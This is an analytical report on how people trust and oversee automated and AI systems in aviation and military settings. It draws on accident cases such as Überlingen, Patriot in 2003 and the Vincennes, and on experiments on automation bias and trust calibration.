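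Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare highly automated systems to tall trees, which fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) The evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments. Her team ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automated, counting both higher levels and later stages of automation as more. They then measured how consistently performance rose or fell with that ranking, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while it worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). As automation increased, people's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall, as did their workload, though less reliably.

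These numbers measure how consistent the pattern was across experiments, so they can't be used to estimate how many more attackers the commander would miss. They are still evidence against the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation, because the team found no level below which automation could be increased without a drawback.

The pattern was stronger in the six experiments where automation went from analysing the situation to choosing the action, with figures of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not test a breakdown. Still, a plausible explanation is that someone who has to choose what to do keeps track of why, and can carry on if the machine stops.

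Air France Flight 447 is the best-known case of a crew who could not take over safely from automation. In 2009, ice on the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots made choices that stalled the plane. Automation normally prevented stalls, so the pilots had little experience of recognising one. Kahn and colleagues also blame the many cockpit alerts, which made it very hard to tell what was happening.

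Most of the 18 experiments used students, and professionals may cope better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and performed no worse when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

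Wickens and colleagues made several objections to this. Each condition had only eight crews, and the awareness test asked which plant readings mattered, when it should have asked what those readings were. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. The most damaging objection is that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the computer system guiding the crews kept working. Good automation would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. The commander needs to know what happens when the automation itself is wrong, and the study did not test that. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect extends to real workplaces.

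Showing people more of what the machine is doing seems to help with some kinds of automation but not others. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped with automated components of a plant, but they did not find the same benefit in a third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures. The commander's AI teammate is more like the automation in the third experiment.

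### Taking control without asking

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of the aircraft without the pilot's approval. It compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) cannot depend on pilot approval, because the pilots who need it most cannot respond. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that hard manoeuvres can make a pilot pass out or become disoriented, and that an overloaded pilot may fixate on a target. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

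The designers gave the collision-avoidance system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch the system off if it kept pulling them out of low attack runs that they had under control. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, accordingly says that the system should activate only when it has to. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

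The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. Within months it made its first save, pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, Air Force Magazine reported. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another survivor, a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness. By December 2026 Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The company sells the system and so has an incentive to publish a high number, but the surviving pilots could dispute a false claim. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions. The US Navy is set to install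 it on two types of jet, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports.

In a 2016 study by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, test pilots' trust in the system depended on whether it avoided needless activations, whether its recovery manoeuvres resembled what they would have flown themselves, and whether training let them see it work.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that people will let a machine take over in a matter of life and death, but the commander's problem is much harder. A false alarm from Auto GCAS usually just spoils the pilot's manoeuvre, while a false alarm in her case could kill 100 passengers. She may also face an enemy that disguises itself, which terrain can't do.

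Boeing's MCAS software also acted without asking the pilots when it pushed down the nose of the 737 Max to prevent stalls. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on three flights. One crew narrowly avoided a crash, but the other two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots could override the software, but an override is little use to someone who has only seconds to work out what the machine is doing. Kahn and colleagues note that Boeing had not explained the change to the pilots well. The pilots' reactions did not match what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger.

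### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

Someone also has to decide in advance whether the person or the machine has the final say when they disagree. Kahn and colleagues describe how the two big aircraft makers differ on this. Airbus builds in hard limits that prevent pilots from flying outside the range it considers safe. Boeing has traditionally used soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits. Both approaches have good safety records when crews know which one they are dealing with.

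On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was working alone at two workstations, noticed late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb. TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate by radio to give opposite instructions, and the cargo plane's unit commanded a descent. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended.

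The cargo pilots followed TCAS, while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his order because he did not know what instruction TCAS had given them. Both aircraft descended, and they collided a little over half a minute after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

In 2004, Germany's accident investigators criticised both the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS command. But they also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules have since made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

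Either plan would probably have worked if everyone had followed it. The Tupolev could have passed below the cargo plane if the cargo plane had stayed level, or above it if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller was a human safeguard, but his intervention in those last seconds made things worse because it reached only one of the two aircraft and he could not see the TCAS instructions. The same could happen on the commander's base if she ordered one missile battery to hold fire while the system, which had not received her order, had already assigned the target to another. Her veto has to reach everything that acts on the system's decision, and everyone involved has to know that it takes priority.

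### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the pilot of a friendly aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one.

Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because incoming ballistic missiles leave very little time. But in some of the incidents, Kahn and colleagues report, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved an attack on an aircraft it had misidentified. Requiring human approval did not prevent these mistakes. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to rote drills in training and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, which together taught crews to react quickly and trust it.

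The British military's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. The aircraft did not answer their IFF query. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

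The crew had a minute, which is longer than the commander has, and could have used some of it to watch the track. But they had learned in training to recognise threats and had little practice in recognising false alarms. A time budget therefore shows whether a person could exercise judgement, but whether they will depends on their training and on what they expect to happen to them if they wait.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described a chain of human and mechanical failures and criticised the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system.

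### What Aegis showed the crew of the Vincennes

The Navy ran Aegis on the opposite principle. It assigned several sailors to identify each radar track and warned them in training that the equipment might be faulty. Yet on 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite that account and go further, presenting the case as an example of algorithm aversion in which the crew rejected the machine's correct answer.

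The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and that its transponder was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One of them had also reported a military Mode II code, but the tapes contained no such signal from the airliner. Flight 655 had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and the investigators thought that the crew member had probably picked up a military aircraft there.

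Aegis had the right data but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its radar could not distinguish types of aircraft, so people had to work out the identity from height, speed, route and transponder codes. The large screens did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

The crew misread the system's data under great stress rather than overruling a correct identification, so teaching people to follow the machine is not the way to prevent another such disaster. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The investigators thought the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. A clearer display might have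 helped, as might a system that analysed the data itself and clearly reported that the aircraft was climbing like an airliner.

In terms of the four stages, Aegis had automated the gathering of information and left much of the analysis to people who were in no state to do it well. Patriot had automated the analysis, got it wrong, and left people to approve the result. The commander's AI teammate would probably have prevented the Vincennes crew's mistake about altitude, but it could still get the analysis wrong, as Patriot did. The Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and the commander would have less time than either crew to notice an error.

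### Targeting in Iran and Ukraine

In today's wars, the number of targets often strains human approval more than the speed of any single target does. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help identify targets, which commanders approve or reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that before 2026, 20 people in one Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and it helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time.

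Maven mostly automates the first two stages, so the 2014 meta-analysis suggests it should do less harm to people's judgement than a system that chooses the action. But with a hundredth as many people, there are far fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake. Faster delivery also doesn't correct outdated information, such as the intelligence reportedly behind the strike on the school in Minab.

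Ukraine's Avengers system, which analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. That is one every 50 seconds, day and night. Ten analysts each working eight hours a day, seven days a week, would have less than three minutes to check each one, which may be plenty for a tank in an open field but hardly enough for a van beside a block of flats. Ukrainian officials say that people still validate the targets and that the system's role is to filter information for them.

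The Cipher Brief's opinion piece warns that tired analysts will approve whatever the system recommends, and says this has already happened elsewhere, including in Gaza. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If that is right, the important human decision came earlier, when someone set that threshold, and slower approvals would have made little difference.

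Ukraine no longer requires individual approval for some tasks, and its Octopus interceptors can find and destroy incoming Russian drones without it. The case for automatic action is strong here because waiting for approval during a mass attack could let through drones that kill people, whereas hitting the wrong drone wastes some equipment. But an interceptor might also hit an aircraft with people in it, so the limits on where and when it may fly are very important.

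Some Ukrainian attack drones can finish an attack by themselves, because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link in the last part of the flight. The operator picks a target on the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it if the link goes dead. A person has to approve the specific target, which the Octopus interceptors don't require, but nobody can withdraw that approval once the link is lost.

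If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, no human can control it for the last 20 seconds. In that time, a soldier could surrender or a child could come out of the house next door. But without the software, a jammed drone carries its explosives to wherever it crashes, which is not obviously safer for bystanders.

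## How trust in a machine forms and how it is matched to reliability

Psychologists have studied how people come to trust a machine based on evidence, such as the exercises and reports the commander depends on, and how closely that trust matches the machine's reliability.

### From first impressions to reliance

People usually have an opinion of a machine before they use it. Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip shape that opinion, sometimes against the evidence. In one experiment they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowing.

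Once people start using a machine, they adjust their trust based on what it does. Whether they rely on it also depends on how good they think they are at the job. People with low trust in the machine and high confidence in their own ability tend to do the work by hand. That confidence can be misplaced, as in one experiment where participants were more confident in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

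How much people rely on a machine affects what they can learn about it. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller and runs the pump by hand never sees how the controller would have done, so the distrust can outlast the fault that caused it. An operator who trusts the controller checks it less, misses some of its faults and may come to trust it even more. Two people with slightly different first impressions can therefore end up with one using the automation for everything and the other never using it. The commander can watch her system identify passing airliners without relying on it, but to see how it handles an engagement she has to let it run one, if only in an exercise.

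Lee and See sort the evidence for trusting a machine into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Trust between people often starts with performance and later comes to depend on motives. Trust in a machine can develop in the reverse order, because a new user may read what the system is for before seeing it do anything.

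Trust based on only one kind of evidence is fragile. If the commander knows only that the system did well in exercises, a single bad mistake could destroy her trust. If she also knows how it weighs speed, route and transponder signals, she may be able to work out what caused the mistake and whether it could happen again.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three standards to judge whether trust in a machine is appropriate. Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) or a particular moment or situation (temporal specificity), and not just to the machine as a whole.

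Suppose three operators estimate how often the commander's system mistakes an airliner for an attacker. As before, the true rate is 4% in tested conditions and 20% in untested ones, and the veto saves lives only if the rate is above about 10%.

| Operator | Estimate, tested conditions | Estimate, untested conditions | What the operator does | Extra deaths per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 5% | 20% | Lets the system act alone in tested conditions, keeps the veto in untested ones | None |
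| Overtrusting | 6% | 6% | Always lets the system act alone | 2.74 in untested conditions |
| Distrusting | 15% | 25% | Always keeps the veto | 1.58 in tested conditions |

If one encounter in ten happens in untested conditions, as in the earlier example, the overtrusting operator's average trust almost exactly matches the system's average reliability. A researcher who compared the two averages would find nothing wrong. Her mistake is that her trust stays the same when the jamming starts. The distrusting operator notices that conditions matter, but she is too pessimistic about all of them.

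Distrust leads to more deaths here because tested conditions are much more common than untested ones. Averaged over all encounters, the distrusting operator loses about 1.4 more lives than the well-calibrated one, and the overtrusting operator loses about 0.3 more. If untested conditions became the norm, as they might once an enemy learned what causes the system to make errors, overtrust would lead to more deaths than distrust.

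### Ten successes and one failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple model of how trust changes with experience. It describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers determine its shape: α, which grows with good experiences, and β, which grows with bad ones. The predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

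trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure a fixed amount to β. In Guo and Yang's illustration, a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50. Suppose the commander starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so her trust is 0.60.

- After one success, trust is 80/120 = 0.67.
- After ten successes, it is 260/300 = 0.87.
- After ten successes and one failure, it is 260/350 = 0.74.

The failure lowers her trust to slightly below its level after three successes, and it would take 17 more successes to recover. If a failure counted for no more than a success, her trust would fall only to 0.81, and seven successes would restore it.

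Even with equal weights, the failure would change her trust more than the success before it. After nine successes she expects another, so the tenth adds only one point out of a hundred, while a failure would take away five. The heavier weight on failure increases the loss to twelve.

Real people show the same kind of drop. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot that delivered materials. Their average trust started at 65.3 out of 100, rose to 76.5 after the robot succeeded and fell to 57.0 after it failed. The failure lowered trust by more than the success had raised it, though an apology brought trust back to 65.6.

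Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. Most participants gave failures more weight than successes. But some people's trust swung up and down in ways the model couldn't predict, and four participants reported very low trust almost throughout.

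Over many trials, the model's prediction settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability and the two weights. With weights of 20 and 50, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78. A trust rating is not an estimate of probability, so 0.78 isn't necessarily too low. But the commander should be careful about giving failures extra weight when she estimates error rates. Her calculation already counts a false alarm as 100 deaths, so if the harm also leads her to overestimate how often false alarms happen, she counts it twice.

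The model assumes that the machine's reliability never changes, so it is a poor guide for a commander when conditions change. Suppose she has seen the system succeed 200 times in clear weather, and her trust has reached 0.99. The enemy then starts jamming, and the system fails five times in a row. Under the model, her trust falls only to 0.93, because the long record of success outweighs the new evidence. After one or two failures, a sensible commander would ask what had changed.

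The order of events also makes no difference in the model. Ten successes and a failure lead to 0.74 whether the failure comes first or last. But Lee and See cite evidence that a bad start does lasting damage to trust, even if the machine later improves. One likely reason is that people who see an early failure stop using the machine and miss the successes that would have changed their minds. A small fault with unpredictable effects can also lower trust more than a large but constant one, because people can learn to allow for a constant error.

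Trust doesn't always grow with time, either. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied 22 teams in a drone simulation like the one Bhatti and colleagues used, again with an experimenter posing as the AI pilot. Trust in the pilot fell between the first session and the second, and it was lowest in the teams that performed worst. However, the researchers staged a hijacking of the drone in the last ten minutes of the final mission, just before they handed out the second trust questionnaire, so the drop may have been a reaction to the hijacking rather than a gradual loss of trust.

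### Whether one unreliable machine lowers trust in the others

If one of the commander's drones keeps misidentifying trucks, she has to decide whether to trust the other three. One unreliable machine can lower people's trust in reliable ones, which psychologists call a pull-down effect.

In an experiment reported in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time, while the other three were always right. Students who had not been told this trusted all four drones about equally. Those who knew each drone's accuracy, and learned after each answer whether they had been right, trusted the unreliable drone less than the others.

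Professionals may judge each machine in a group separately, without needing different names or capabilities to tell them apart. Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, where the pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that an unreliable drone added to the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and capabilities made no clear difference.

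The contrast between the pilots and the students may be due to the pilots' experience or to the different tasks. The pilots' job was to look for errors, while the students could accept a drone's answer without looking at the photograph. With only 13 pilots, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Lyons told Dolan that the study needed repeating with other people and in other settings.

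The pull-down effect was a mistake in Shaw's experiment because the other three drones were perfectly reliable, but it is sometimes justified. If all four drones run the same software, an error by one is evidence about the rest, and the commander should trust them less until she knows the cause. If the cause is a cracked lens on one drone, she has no reason to trust the others less. Lee and See report studies in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently, which suggests that people can distinguish an isolated fault from a shared one.

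People also seem to treat human and machine teammates differently. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), which covers medicine and advising, reports that people trusted a human expert less after the expert failed, even when an AI or another check had prevented a bad outcome. Their trust in the AI changed comparatively little, though the researchers did not test whether the difference between these changes was statistically significant.

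### What predicts trust

Two meta-analyses, led by Peter Hancock in 2011 and Alexandra Kaplan in 2021, examined what makes people trust robots and AI. The National Academies group the factors they identified by whether they concern the person, the technology, or the environment in which the two work together. In Hancock's analysis, the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust, and the environment had a moderate one.

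This is reassuring, since trust should depend mostly on performance. But a link between performance and trust does not show that people trust the machine the right amount. All three operators in the table could trust a good system more than a bad one and still make different decisions about the veto.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people who tended to trust machines generally also trusted the particular AI systems described to them, but that a tendency to trust other people mostly made no difference. Trusting people are not necessarily careless. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but they say this needs more research.

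### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. The most widely used, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 items, such as "I am confident in the system". In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, participants read descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Some versions described a system that performed well or behaved with integrity, and others described one that did not. Scores differed between the good and bad versions by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. A three-item version of the scale also worked well.

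Short questionnaires are useful because people don't have time to fill in a long one during an air raid. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two established questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. However, *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that existing surveys, designed for human relationships or for automation, may miss what is distinctive about teams of people and autonomous systems.

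A bigger problem is that people's answers about trust may not predict what they do. The scores in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* strongly predicted whether participants said they would use the AI, but no participant had to use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) observed real use in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated flying tasks to do at once, with automation available for each. The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

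The aviators' use of the automation did vary with the task and their workload. They were more likely to switch it on unprompted for tracking a target and managing resources than for communications or system monitoring. When the system prompted them to use it, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high. A commander who accepts her system's offer during a busy raid may therefore be doing so because she is overloaded rather than because she trusts it.

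The study was small, and each trial lasted only about five minutes, which may have been too short for the aviators to notice how reliable the automation was. Hartzler found a closer match between reported trust and behaviour by asking participants about their trust during the task. Behaviour that indicated high trust was more common when they reported high trust. A questionnaire given after the task may miss changes in trust that affect behaviour during it.

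Physiological signs could in principle track trust without interrupting anyone. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from soldiers in a simulator. Those that correlated with trust in autonomous systems included heart rate, breathing rate, brain activity and variation in pupil size. Even if none of the 300 were related to trust, about 15 on average would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Crowell and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and plan to check the results in experiments that deliberately change trust. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their analysis because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust; the commander's heart would probably beat faster during an attack however much she trusted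 the system.

Two trust questionnaires may measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared trust scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* and found two distinct trust constructs rather than a single attitude. The National Academies recommend studying distrust separately, since it may be more than a low level of trust. The US Department of Defense set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023, according to Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*.

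### Confidence, explanations and practice

Telling people how accurate a machine is can make their trust more accurate without improving their decisions much. The informed students in Shaw's experiment gave the unreliable drone lower trust ratings but identified targets only slightly better than the uninformed ones. The National Academies cite several other studies in which calibrated trust was not enough to improve performance. One reason is that people who make the same mistakes as the machine may rightly doubt its answer but have no better one.

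A system can also report its confidence in a particular answer. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. The benefit depends on the doubt appearing in answers that are more likely to be wrong. A system as overconfident as the Air Force's experimental targeting program would make users' trust match its reliability less well.

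In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model, some with supporting explanations. The explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People seem to take a plausible explanation partly as a sign of competence, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The commander would do better with something she can check, such as the aircraft's altitude over the last minute, than with a fluent paragraph about why it is probably hostile.

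Another approach is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. One made them wait for the advice, and the other showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least. Committing first would stop the commander from simply copying the system's answer, but it would leave her only about five seconds to compare that answer with her own.

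Practice has the advantage that people can do it beforehand. Lee and See describe experiments in which people doing several jobs at once were bad at noticing when reliable automation failed, and experienced pilots did no better. People whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost every failure. In a flight simulation, participants who took back one automated task, monitoring the engines, for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards.

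Knowing what a failure looks like also helps. People will keep using automation with a known fault, and can learn to work around the fault if it is consistent. The commander could ask for exercises in which her instructors jam the radar or feed the system the track of an airliner on an unusual course, without telling her which tracks they have altered. She would then see some of the system's false alarms, which ordinary exercises may rarely produce, and learn which signs on her own screens identify them.

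## Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments on lethal decisions

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is known to be at least as good as the alternative. Experiments on simulated killing seem to show both. American students gave in to a robot that was answering at random, while Israeli soldiers were less willing to approve a strike based on information from an AI system than from a human officer.

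### Following a robot's random advice

In an early study of over-reliance, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had people follow a guide robot on an ordinary errand, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot during this staged emergency, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

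*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested the same tendency with simulated drone strikes. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it contradicted each participant in half of the 12 trials, whatever the right answer was.

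The experiment involved 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. They changed their minds about whether to fire at similar rates, 61.9% and 66.7%.

As a result, accuracy fell when the robot disagreed. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but only 53.8% of their final answers in these trials were right. For the online participants, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. In the other half of the trials, people almost always kept their first answer, so the loss over all 12 trials was about half as large.

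A score of 41.3% is worse than tossing a coin. Random advice can have this effect because people who are usually right at first will usually be wrong if they switch. A student who always switched would have been right in only about 28% of the disagreements.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students gave in as often to a projected image as to a life-size machine in the room. Online participants gave in 65% of the time to a machine that showed its opinion in a text box, and 68% or 69% of the time to machines that talked.

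Participants had some reason to give in to the robot. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random. Those who gave in had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, against about 66 for those who stood firm, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Someone who is close to guessing and thinks the adviser is better should switch. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

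People were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to cause harm may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. If so, the commander would be more likely to resist her system when it mistakes an airliner for an attacker than when it makes the opposite mistake. But they stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting.

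### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to the commander's. Respondents had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In the next ten trials, they had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

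In most trials, an adviser then gave an opinion and respondents could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or "still undergoing testing". The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. They scored each respondent's background in AI from 0 to 1, using quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience with the technology. They then fitted a curve to the probability *p* of switching after advice from an AI. If *B* is the score, and other characteristics stay the same,

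log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + 1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

People switch more as their score rises from zero because of the *B* term, but the *B*² term eventually outweighs it. Switching peaks at a score of 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The average respondent scored 0.23, so for most people a little more knowledge went with more reliance.

Horowitz and Kahn report a predicted switching rate of 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% at the peak and 16% for people with the highest scores. The 16% appears to be the value for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the survey was 0.86, for which the same formula gives about 19%. The evidence that experts rely on AI less than complete beginners do is therefore weak, though the raw averages also rise and then fall.

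Switching answers could be the right choice, because the advice was right about half the time. The results for respondents who had done badly during practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. When those with little background in AI switched, they corrected an error about as often as they introduced one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of switches were corrections.

### West Point cadets and civilians

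In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Those civilians had answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

In the easier trials, where people could check the AI's advice against a picture guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals seem to include trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates are about twice as high mainly because about half the trials are left out. On either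 measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

The results for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of their 516 trials (44.4%) and civilians in 718 of 1,592 (45.1%). They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But if the AI was right in about half of the cadets' trials, or 258, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

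A likelier explanation is that the researchers counted everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, including people whose first answer was right. The cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did as well in these trials, their first answer was already right in about 200 of the 229 cases, which leaves about 30 real rejections. The civilians were right only 52% of the time in practice, so the same reasoning leaves about 300 of their 718 cases. Real rejections would then make up 6% of all the cadets' trials and 19% of the civilians'.

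These estimates are rough because time pressure probably made both groups less accurate than they were in practice. Still, the figure of about 45% is not a usable rate of algorithm aversion, and the similar figures for the two groups may hide a real advantage for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

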